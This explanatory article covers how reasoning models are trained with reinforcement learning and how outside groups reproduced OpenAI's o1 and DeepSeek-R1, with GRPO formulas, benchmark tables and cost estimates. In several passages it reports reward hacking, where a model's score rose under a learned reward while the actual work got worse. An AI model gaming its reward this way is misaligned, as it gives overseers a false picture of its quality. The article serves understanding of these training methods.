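# Open reproductions of reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, and what they show about how AI capabilities spread

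## How a reasoning model is trained, and what counts as reproducing one

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought, its intermediate working, before a final answer. The US company OpenAI announced the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024 and kept the method secret. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had similar scores, along with its weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and an account of its training. Many outside groups then tried to repeat parts of the work with open code and data. People call nearly all of these efforts reproductions, although they differ widely in what they repeat. Those differences affect what the efforts show about how long an advanced capability stays with the company that first built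 it.

### From base model to reinforcement learning

Pretraining comes first and uses the most computing power. Developers take a network with random parameters and adjust it over trillions of tokens of text until it predicts each next token well, which produces a base model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), notes that a base model has learned to continue text, not to follow instructions. Given a question, it may answer or continue with a list of similar questions.

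The usual remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers assemble prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate them. SFT applies the same arithmetic as pretraining to different text. Every token of every example counts equally, and the procedure doesn't test the answers the model would write unaided.

Reinforcement learning trains the model on those unaided answers. The model writes an answer to a prompt (a rollout), a scoring procedure gives it a reward, and an update makes the tokens of well-rewarded answers more probable and those of badly rewarded answers less so. In the older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a checking program instead, and the model gets a fixed reward if the program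 finds its answer correct and nothing otherwise.

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) gave RLVR its name. The team, at the US non-profit Allen Institute for AI, started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and fine-tuned them on about 939,000 prompts. They then tuned the models on preferences between pairs of answers, and finished with RLVR on school and competition mathematics and on instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs. RLVR brought modest gains. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 84.3 to 87.6 percent on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 42.0 to 43.7 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems. The 70-billion-parameter model gained 0.7 points on MATH and nothing on GSM8K, where it already scored 93.5 percent. The team also limited the larger model's answers to 2,048 tokens, a sixteenth of what DeepSeek later allowed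 R1, which left little room for the long chains of thought that mark a reasoning model.

Mathematics and code suit this kind of training because checking an answer is much easier than finding one. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a program extracts the model's final answer and compares the two. For a programming task, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. Neither check needs a human judge or a second network, and a fixed rule is harder to exploit than a learned one. DeepSeek's researchers gave this as a reason for avoiding learned reward models on R1's reasoning tasks. They said such models are prone to reward hacking during large-scale training, meaning that the score rises without the work improving.

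Fixed rules also have faults. Lambert and colleagues found that looking for the final answer to a MATH problem in three formats instead of one could raise the same model's score by up to 10 points. Tests for code can be too lenient. HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, has an average of 7.7 tests per problem. On HumanEval+, which adds more tests, the smaller Tülu model's score falls from 83.9 to 79.2 percent, presumably because some wrong programs had passed the original tests. A check on the final answer also ignores the working, so a flawed chain of thought that ends in the right answer earns full reward. Much useful work has no answer key, and *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) describes the failure of rule-based rewards to extend to complex tasks as a key limitation of RLVR.

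### Group Relative Policy Optimization

A correct answer carries more information when the model nearly always gets the question wrong than when it nearly always gets it right, so the reward alone is a poor guide to how much an answer should change the model. Reinforcement learning therefore uses the advantage, which is the reward minus the expected reward. The standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), estimates the expected reward with a value model, an additional network that is typically about as large as the model being trained. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which removes the value model. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the expected reward.

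For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to maximise

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)\right],\qquad \rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_i\mid q)}$$

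Here $q$ is the question and $o_i$ the $i$-th answer. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the slightly earlier version that wrote the answers, so $\rho_i$ is the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the earlier one. Multiplying by $A_i$ makes good answers more probable and bad ones less. The clip limits how far one batch can move the model. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, an answer with a positive advantage brings no further gain once it is 1.2 times as probable as before. The last term, with weight $\beta$, penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. This whole-answer version comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The original in *DeepSeekMath* applies the ratio token by token and averages over each answer's length, a choice that outside groups later revised.

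Suppose the model writes 8 answers to a question and 2 are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each correct answer gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73$ and each wrong one gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 = -0.58$. The total advantage of the two correct answers is equal in size and opposite in sign to that of the six wrong ones. If only 1 of the 8 were correct, its advantage would be +2.65 and the others would get −0.38 each, so a correct answer gets a larger advantage when correct answers are rarer.

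If all 8 answers are correct, or all 8 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes.) The question then contributes nothing to the update except the penalty for drift. Under GRPO, the model therefore learns only from questions it sometimes gets right, which makes the starting model and the choice of problems very important. Larger groups help with questions the model rarely solves, but not with questions it never solves. If the model solves a question 5 percent of the time, a group of 8 answers has a 66 percent chance of containing no correct answer, while a group of 64, the number used in *DeepSeekMath*, has about a 4 percent chance.

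Combining RLVR with GRPO appeals to groups with little hardware because it needs less memory than human-feedback training with PPO. Wang and colleagues count four networks that PPO keeps in memory: the model being trained, the reference copy, the reward model and the value model. Raschka explains in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* that RLVR removes the reward model and GRPO removes the value model.

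The two savings are independent and came from different work. *DeepSeekMath* used GRPO with a learned reward model, while Lambert and colleagues used a checking program with PPO. For R1, DeepSeek combined GRPO with rule-based checks. Both parts of that method had been published by the end of November 2024, and GRPO was published before o1 was released.

### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI has not disclosed whether it trained o1 with anything like GRPO. *Learning to reason with LLMs*, OpenAI's announcement of 12 September 2024, attributes the model to a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm. It reports that accuracy rose steadily as OpenAI used more computing power for reinforcement learning, and also as the finished model used more to write a longer chain of thought for each question. OpenAI plotted both results with computing power on a logarithmic scale, so each further step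 up in accuracy required multiplying the computing power rather than adding a fixed amount.

The most prominent evidence came from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong US high-school students. Each year has two papers of 15 problems, so each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points out of 100. On the 2024 papers, o1 averaged 74 percent with one answer per problem, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, solved about a tenth of the problems. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, o1 scored 77.3 percent and GPT-4o scored 50.6. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that on the full GPQA set of 448 questions, experts in the field scored 65 percent, and skilled people from other fields scored 34 percent after searching the web for half an hour or more per question. Later reports on reasoning models usually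 add *LiveCodeBench* (2024), a coding benchmark whose makers keep adding new problems to limit contamination (the presence of test questions in a model's training data).

OpenAI published neither the algorithm nor the training data, and it hid the raw chain of thought. The announcement included a handful of sample chains from o1-preview, the early version released that day, but users saw only a model-written summary. Outside researchers had to infer what they could from the length of the hidden reasoning. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), an early test of o1-preview, relies on counts of the hidden tokens. OpenAI said it hid the chain of thought because it wanted to monitor it for signs of manipulation, which meant not training acceptable behaviour into that text, and because it did not want to show users the unfiltered result. It also cited "competitive advantage".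 Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that OpenAI wanted to keep other developers from training their models on o1's reasoning.

OpenAI was also secretive about o1's successors. In December 2025, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scored the company 0 on disclosing how it had acquired the data for o3 and o4-mini.

### Counting correct answers: pass@k

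OpenAI gave three AIME scores for o1. The model scored 74 percent with one answer per problem, 83 percent with the most common answer among 64 samples, and 93 percent when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 samples. These scores belong to the full o1, which OpenAI had not yet released in September 2024. The version it had released, o1-preview, scored 44.6 percent with one answer per problem. A claim to have matched o1 therefore has to specify both the model and the sampling method.

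The common unit is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. Pass@1 is plain accuracy. For larger k, one could draw k answers and see whether any is right, but the result would be very noisy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead draw a larger number of answers, n, count the correct ones, c, and compute

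$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over all problems. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain no correct one. There is a tempting shortcut, which is to take the observed success rate $\hat{p}$ and compute $1-(1-\hat{p})^k$, but it gives results that are slightly too low on average. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a convenient case with 200 samples, 50 of them correct. Pass@1 is 0.25. Pass@10 is 0.948 by the formula and 0.944 by the shortcut (the guide prints 0.94).

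A high pass@k does not mean that a user would get the right answer, because someone still has to pick it out of the k attempts. Chen and colleagues had a model that solved 37.7 percent of the HumanEval problems with one attempt and 77.5 percent within 100 attempts. When they used the model's own confidence to select one of the 100, the figure dropped to 44.5 percent. So pass@k for large k measures whether a model can solve a problem at all, and pass@1 measures how reliably it does. This distinction is central to the dispute over whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes existing ones more dependable. It also matters for training, because the chance that a GRPO group of 8 attempts at a question contains any success to learn from is the model's pass@8 on that question.

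### Four things called reproduction

*o1-Coder* (December 2024) described itself as "an o1 replication for coding" and listed fifteen other projects and products as notable similar work. Nobody outside OpenAI knew how o1 worked, so none of these could be a replication in the usual scientific sense of repeating the same procedure and comparing results. People still use "replication" for four different achievements, each of which supports a different conclusion about how capabilities spread.

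The loosest kind of reproduction is matching scores. A developer builds a model by any method and reports that it matches o1 on AIME or GPQA. This shows that the capability, or at least the part the benchmark measures, is no longer exclusive to OpenAI. It doesn't show whether the developer found OpenAI's method or a different one. Small leads also need care, since three percentage points on a 30-problem exam is about one problem.

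A second group of projects repeats the reinforcement learning step on a base model that someone else pretrained. Most university work is of this kind because of cost. Lambert and colleagues report that their final reinforcement learning runs took 65 hours on 8 processors for the 8-billion-parameter model, 60 hours on 48 for the 70-billion model and 46 hours on 256 for the 405-billion model. Those runs used 520, 2,880 and roughly 11,800 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI processor running for one hour). Meta had already paid for the pretraining. Success in such a project is good evidence that another group can make the published step work, but much weaker evidence that the group could have produced the model from scratch, because GRPO can only build on what the base model already gets right some of the time.

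Imitation, or distillation, skips reinforcement learning. The developer fine-tunes a smaller model on the written chains of thought of a strong reasoning model. DeepSeek did this with R1's outputs, and Raschka distinguishes the resulting small models from R1 because they learned to reason by supervised fine-tuning. Distillation can pass on an ability without showing that the imitator could have created it, and it depends on access to the stronger model's reasoning. OpenAI prevented the most direct form of distillation from o1 by hiding its chain of thought, but anyone could distill R1 once DeepSeek released it.

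In the most demanding sense, reproducing a reasoning model means rebuilding the whole pipeline, from the pretraining text through fine-tuning to reinforcement learning, with every component available for inspection. Only this would show that a group needs nothing from a leading laboratory beyond its published ideas. Such reproductions are rare. *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard (Lambert, 2026), lists seven fully open projects that have been important for research since 2022 and marks only one, Olmo 3 of November 2025, as a reasoning model.

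### Open weights and full openness

Which of these an outside group can attempt depends on what the original developer has released. Users of a closed model such as o1 send questions to the company's servers and get answers back. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights, run them and train them further. This allows distillation and further reinforcement learning, but doesn't reveal how the model was made. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and recipe. Lambert describes a spectrum between open-weight and fully open models, and places the chip company NVIDIA's Nemotron models in the middle because NVIDIA publishes much but not all of their data. Licences also vary. DeepSeek's weights carry the permissive MIT licence, while Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model of July 2026, requires a separate agreement from inference services (companies that run the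 model for others) with more than 20 million dollars in revenue.

Formal definitions differ on where openness begins. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) ranks releases in three classes by how complete they are. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, sets a single threshold for AI. The developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer need not release data that it cannot share, so a system can meet this definition without being fully open.

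A release can be open about its own training stages and still depend on closed work, as Tülu 3 does. Its developers describe it as fully open, which is accurate for the stages they ran, down to the individual datasets. But they started from Meta's base models, which have open weights and no public pretraining data. They also used GPT-4o to write many of the mathematics solutions in the fine-tuning set and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the Python programs. Anyone who repeats the recipe from the published files therefore relies on work by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose own methods are not public.

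Soon after R1's release, participants in a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, *DeepSeek-R1: does it conform to OSAID?*, found that DeepSeek had published the weights under the MIT licence and a paper describing the approach, but neither adequate information about the data nor the code used to process it and train the model. R1 reached only Class III, the lowest class in the Model Openness Framework. The same thread includes an announcement by Clem Delangue, chief executive of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, that its science team had begun to reproduce R1 in full and would publish the missing training data and scripts.

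## What developers reported: from guesses about o1 to a published recipe

In the autumn of 2024, researchers who wanted to copy o1 had OpenAI's two scaling plots, a few sample chains of thought and a price list. Many guessed that o1 worked by search, trying several next steps at each point in a solution and continuing from the most promising. In January 2025 DeepSeek published a simpler method that reached scores similar to o1's without search. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, reported a similar finding on the same day.

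### Guesses about o1

The guesses drew on two older ideas, tree search and process reward models. Tree search treats a solution as a path through a tree, where each branch is a possible next step. Monte Carlo tree search, which Google DeepMind used in its Go program AlphaGo, samples many branches and uses the results to decide which to explore further. A process reward model is a network that scores each step of a solution, whereas the checking programs in RLVR score only the final answer. Search over reasoning needs something like a process reward model because the program has to compare unfinished solutions.

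Shortly after o1's release, Nathan Lambert of the Tülu 3 team guessed in Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1* that the model wrote several candidates for each reasoning step and rated them before going on. Part of his evidence was the price of o1-preview, which was $60 per million output tokens. He doubted that the model was larger than GPT-4o, so he looked for something else that would use enough computing power to explain the price. In the sample chains of thought, o1 also backtracked and checked its work, which ordinary models rarely did. OpenAI staff had said that o1 was a single model, which Lambert took to mean that one network both wrote the steps and scored them. He expected o1 to be harder to reproduce openly than ChatGPT had been, and thought a reproduction would require good process reward models and expensive hand-written reasoning to start from.

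Between 12 September and 8 October 2024, a group centred on Shanghai Jiao Tong University built a small system along these lines. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) say in *O1 Replication Journey* that they wanted to document the attempt rather than match o1. They built search trees for mathematics problems and used a process reward model to judge the steps. From each tree they took a path that included some wrong turns before reaching the right answer, and they had a language model write the remarks connecting a mistake to its correction. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 327 of these examples scored about 8 points higher on a 500-problem subset of MATH than the same model trained on direct solutions.

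The team called this the most crucial part of o1's technology that it had decoded, but the experiment could not establish that because it compared only two styles of supervised fine-tuning on one small model and involved no reinforcement learning. The results do support the narrower claim that a model can learn more from worked solutions that include errors and corrections than from error-free ones.

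Six weeks later, the same group reported in the second part of *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) that it had stopped building trees and had instead collected long solutions from OpenAI's o1 models. Because OpenAI hid the real chain of thought, the group had to word its prompts so that the model would write out its reasoning in the visible answer. It then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-72B, an open-weight mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on tens of thousands of these solutions. The fine-tuned model solved 13 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems. In the same tests, o1-preview solved 12 and o1-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI had tuned for mathematics and code, solved 21.

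The title of that report claims to surpass o1-preview, based on solving one more problem. More importantly, Huang and colleagues wrote that this kind of imitation was widespread and that many groups did not disclose it, at a time when several companies were announcing models to rival o1. They did not name the groups or offer evidence against any particular model. But they had shown that a group could easily match o1-preview's score by copying, so a matching score was no longer evidence that a developer had worked out how to train such a model. They also kept their own training set private, citing OpenAI's terms of use.

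By the end of the year many researchers doubted that o1 ran an explicit search when it answered a question, but others still made search central to their plans for reproducing it. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap from Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, divided the work into four parts: giving a model human-like reasoning habits, designing rewards, searching for good solutions, and learning from what the search found. Search was meant to produce better training examples than plain sampling would, and to improve the finished model's answers. The paper warned that more searching could make those answers worse, because a reward model trained on ordinary answers may misjudge the unusual ones that a long search turns up.

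Two companies had meanwhile released previews of their own reasoning models. DeepSeek opened R1-Lite to users on 20 November 2024, and about a week later Alibaba's Qwen team released the weights of QwQ-32B-Preview, a much smaller model than R1 would be. DeepSeek later listed QwQ-32B-Preview at 50.0 percent on AIME 2024, compared with the 44.6 percent that OpenAI had given for o1-preview. Neither company published a training recipe with its preview, so the releases showed that others had caught up with o1-preview on this exam, but not how they had done it.

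DeepSeek's researchers had tried both popular ideas, process reward models and tree search, and given them up, as they explain in *DeepSeek-R1*. For process reward models, they found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and harder to decide whether a step was correct. Automatic labels were unreliable, and human labels were too slow to collect at scale. A learned scorer also encouraged reward hacking. For tree search, they had the model mark its reasoning steps and used a value model to judge partial solutions and guide the search. They then trained both models on the solutions found and repeated the cycle. But text has far more possible continuations than a board game. When the team capped the number of branches, the search got stuck on mediocre solutions, and the team never managed to train a value model good enough to keep the cycle improving.

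The researchers add that these failures don't prove the methods unworkable, and that both can help a finished model choose among candidate answers. R1 therefore shows that a developer could reach o1's scores without tree search or step-level rewards, but not how OpenAI reached them. R1's price does weaken the argument that o1 was expensive because it used search. Lambert's *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (Interconnects, 2025), published the day after R1's release, reports that DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens when OpenAI was charging $60 for o1. A model that writes one long chain of thought was evidently cheap enough to serve, and OpenAI's price may have reflected the lack of competitors more than the cost of any hidden search.

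### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained the first of two reasoning models, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to a base model without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. The researchers suspected that human examples might limit what the model could discover, since people tend to leave checking and false starts out of the solutions they write.

The base model was DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. It uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, which reduces the computation needed to run it. DeepSeek had pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. For R1-Zero, the researchers put each question in a short template that asked for reasoning between one pair of tags and an answer between another, but did not tell the model how to reason. Rule-based checks then gave equally weighted rewards for a correct answer and for using the tags properly.

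Each training step used 32 questions with 16 sampled answers per question, or 512 answers in all, and GRPO compared each answer with the other 15 to the same question. The run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers. The Tülu 3 team had normally trained for hundreds of steps, according to Interconnects, so this run was on a much larger scale than earlier published reinforcement learning work.

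R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent over the run, with one answer per problem. Taking the most common of several answers brought it to 86.7 percent. The starting score matters as much as the final one, because a model that gets a question right 15.6 percent of the time will produce at least one correct answer in about 93 percent of groups of 16, so GRPO has correct answers to reinforce from the beginning. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the paper for the journal *Nature*, similarly says in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that the right answer was often already among V3-Base's attempts, and that training made it the most likely one.

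The model improved most on hard problems. Its accuracy on the hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels rose from about 55 to about 90 percent. On the three easiest levels, it soon reached 90 to 95 percent and stayed there.

The answers also grew longer, although length was not rewarded. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent as at the start. DeepSeek's researchers describe an "aha moment" in which the model interrupts its own algebra to reconsider, and they present the sharp rise of "wait" after about step 8,000 as a sign that the model learned new ways to reflect at particular stages of training. But at step 8,200 the team doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped. The higher limit may explain some of the increase in reflection.

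Kambhampati objects to reading more into these passages. The reward depends on the final answer, so every token in a successful response gets the same credit, including those in tangents and dead ends. Nothing in the training favours text that accurately describes how the model got its answer.

R1-Zero switched between Chinese and English in the middle of its reasoning, wrote text that was hard to read, and followed instructions poorly. The method also depended heavily on the starting model. DeepSeek first tried it on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Neither made meaningful progress on AIME, and both began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve. After more than 10,000 training steps, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model reached 47.0 percent on AIME 2024, well below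 R1-Zero's score.

The same paper includes a run on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba had pretrained for mathematics. The trained model scored 22.3 percent, while Alibaba's own instruction-following version scored 7.9 percent. A small base model with the right pretraining could therefore learn something from this method, even though DeepSeek's first small models had not.

### From R1-Zero to R1

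DeepSeek built R1, the model meant for the public, in four stages. It started again from V3-Base and used R1-Zero mainly as a source of training examples.

1. **Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples.** The team sampled solutions from R1-Zero, kept those that were correct and readable, and had people and language models rewrite them in a conversational first-person style. DeepSeek calls this the cold start.
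2. **Reinforcement learning on reasoning.** This largely repeated the R1-Zero procedure, with an extra reward for the share of words in the intended language. That reward slightly lowered coding scores in a separate test on a smaller model, but DeepSeek kept it because people preferred the result.
3. **Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples.** Roughly 600,000 were reasoning problems, for which the team sampled several answers from the stage-two model and kept only correct ones. The other 200,000 covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. The team trained V3-Base on this set rather than continuing with the stage-two model.
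4. **Reinforcement learning on everything.** Rule-based checks scored the reasoning tasks, and learned reward models scored helpfulness and harmlessness.

In the second stage, DeepSeek set GRPO's clip parameter $\varepsilon$ to 10, where 0.2 is a common value. Under the formula given earlier, training can then keep raising a good answer's probability until it is 11 times as high as before, so the clip hardly restrains the model. The researchers report that lower values cut off learning for many tokens and hurt performance, while higher ones risked instability. An outside group that used the common value would have run a noticeably different procedure.

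The fourth stage lasted 1,700 steps, and the team used the learned preference rewards only in the last 400. Longer use led to reward hacking. In one test, the helpfulness score kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming.

The following scores from *DeepSeek-R1* show what each stage changed. All are percentages except the Codeforces score, which is a chess-style rating from a programming contest site. Aider tests code editing, SimpleQA tests factual recall, IF-Eval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model.

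| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1, stage 1 | R1, stage 2 | R1, stage 3 | R1, final | o1 (Dec. 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | 95.9 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 | 2061 |
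| Aider | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 | – |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 | – |

R1-Zero already had nearly all of R1's ability in competition mathematics, and it did better than R1 on GPQA's science questions. The cold start lowered the AIME score by 19 points relative to R1-Zero, and the next stage recovered most of the loss. The full pipeline mainly improved coding, instruction following and how much people liked the answers. For anyone who wanted to reproduce the reasoning rather than the product, the important part of the recipe was the simple part that produced R1-Zero.

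### How close R1 came to o1

R1 and o1 performed about equally well on mathematics and competitive programming. The 0.6-point difference on AIME is less than a fifth of one problem. OpenAI's model kept a clear lead on factual recall and code editing, and a smaller one on GPQA. So "matching o1" is accurate for tasks with checkable answers, which DeepSeek trained on most heavily, but overstates R1's performance as a whole.

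The comparison isn't controlled, because each company tested its own model. DeepSeek's researchers had trouble using o1 from mainland China, so they took its scores from OpenAI's publications. They averaged R1's AIME score over 64 attempts per problem, which removes most of the luck from sampling, but the exam still has only a small number of problems.

Contamination is another concern, because AIME 2024 took place months before the July 2024 cutoff of V3-Base's training text. DeepSeek removed any passage that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question or its solution, which discarded about six million texts in mathematics alone. The researchers acknowledge that this filter can't catch paraphrases. A 15-problem AIME paper from 2025 is a better check, because it didn't exist at the cutoff. R1 solved 75 percent of the problems and o1 solved 80 percent. R1's score was a little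 lower than on the 2024 problems, but still far too high to come mostly from memory of old questions.

### Kimi k1.5

Moonshot AI published its report on Kimi k1.5, a model that handles both images and text, on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. Its developers wrote that earlier published work on reinforcement learning had not produced competitive results, and described a method that did. They too did not use Monte Carlo tree search, process reward models, or the value model of standard PPO. They credited their success to longer chains of thought during training and to improvements in the update rule. They reported 77.5 percent on AIME 2024 and 96.2 percent on MATH-500, again about level with o1.

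The two papers came out at the same time, so neither company could have taken the recipe from the other's. This makes their agreement more informative than if one had appeared a month later. The two teams had separately concluded that a strong base model, checkable problems and a lot of plain sampling were enough, and had rejected the same complicated methods. Moonshot did not release Kimi k1.5's weights, so outsiders could test it only through the company's own service, and R1 became the model that people built on.

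### What R1 cost to train

The January version of DeepSeek's paper gave no cost for R1. DeepSeek added one for the peer-reviewed version, which *Nature* published in September 2025. It used 512 of NVIDIA's H800 processors, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and roughly 80 hours to train R1. Creating the fine-tuning data took another 5,000 GPU-hours. The total is therefore

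$$512 \times 198 + 512 \times 80 + 5{,}000 \approx 147{,}000 \text{ GPU-hours},$$

or $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. (DeepSeek also describes the 80 hours as "about 4 days", which would be 96 hours and would add some $16,000.)

This figure covers only the final runs. Pretraining the base model cost far more. DeepSeek had published that cost, calculated at the same rental price, in its V3 technical report in December 2024.

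| Item | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **Total for R1** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |
| Pretraining of V3-Base | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending V3-Base to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| **Total for V3-Base** | **2,783,000** | **$5,566,000** |

The reasoning stages thus account for about 5 percent of the $5.86 million total. A company that already had a base model as good as V3-Base could add reasoning for a small fraction of the base model's cost, and the two main runs together took less than twelve days. A company without such a model would have had to spend about twenty times as much, unless it could download one.

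The pretraining figure of 2.664 million GPU-hours is arithmetically plausible, although it drew a good deal of suspicion. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens require about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. To finish in the reported time, each GPU would have had to average about 340 trillion operations per second. That is about a third of the H800's rated peak at 16-bit precision, which is ordinary for a large training run. The calculation can't confirm how many hours DeepSeek used.

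Both totals omit many costs. The R1 total excludes DeepSeek's preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, which ran on older A100 processors. It also excludes the small models that failed to improve, the work on tree search and process rewards, salaries, and the purchase of the processors. The V3 total excludes earlier research and trial runs. So $294,000 is a fair estimate of what it would cost to repeat R1's final runs with the recipe, data and base model already available, but a poor estimate of what DeepSeek spent to find the recipe.

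### What DeepSeek released and withheld

DeepSeek released the weights of R1, R1-Zero and six smaller models distilled from R1, along with code for running them. V3-Base was already available. The MIT licence let anyone modify the models and train new ones on their outputs.

DeepSeek withheld its training code and V3-Base's pretraining data. Its researchers gave the journal's reviewers the questions and examples used for R1's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They also announced a public release of this data in the preprint, but the preprint has only a placeholder where the web address should be.

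Lambert complained in Interconnects that the January version of the recipe didn't specify the rewards precisely and contained almost nothing about the training questions or the software for running reinforcement learning at this scale. He considered the data absolutely crucial. The later version adds much of what was missing, with learning rates, the makeup of each reward, a description of the software, and counts of the questions used, including 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in competitive programming and 22,000 in science. Groups that set out to reproduce R1 in early 2025 had none of these numbers and had to assemble their own problem sets.

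### How much a developer's report can prove

Open weights make some of DeepSeek's claims easy to test. Anyone with enough hardware can run R1 on a new exam instead of trusting the company. V3-Base and R1-Zero, the models before and after the R1-Zero training run, are also available, so outsiders can confirm that V3-Base is weak at competition mathematics and R1-Zero is strong. But they can't tell from the weights what happened during training, or whether DeepSeek used any data that it didn't mention.

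Some of the published details are hard to reconcile. At 32 questions per step, 10,400 steps make about 333,000 question draws. DeepSeek's researchers equate this with 1.6 passes through the training set, which implies about 208,000 questions, yet they list fewer than 90,000 reasoning questions. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a different question set for R1-Zero, but readers can't check. Kambhampati told Science News that by submitting to review "DeepSeek basically showed its hand", letting others verify and improve the method. But peer review can only partly resolve such discrepancies, because reviewers read a paper and question its authors but don't normally repeat a training run on 512 processors.

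The hardest claim to verify is that reinforcement learning alone produced the reasoning. V3-Base was trained on a large amount of mathematics and code, along with web pages containing answers by OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek says it did not include deliberately. DeepSeek tried to address this with the run on Qwen2-Math-7B. Alibaba released that model in August 2024, before OpenAI released o1, so its training text can't have contained o1's reasoning. After reinforcement learning, it still scored well above the ordinary instruction-tuned version on AIME. This is decent evidence that the method doesn't need a reasoning model to copy from, but weaker evidence about R1 itself, because the small model reached only 22 percent.

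### What near-simultaneous success suggests about secrecy

DeepSeek and Moonshot reported o1-level scores 130 days after OpenAI's announcement, and the Qwen team had already passed o1-preview on AIME. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that this confirmed that "new technical recipes normally aren't moats", meaning that a new method rarely protects a company from competitors for long, because a demonstration or a leak is usually enough to spread the knowledge.

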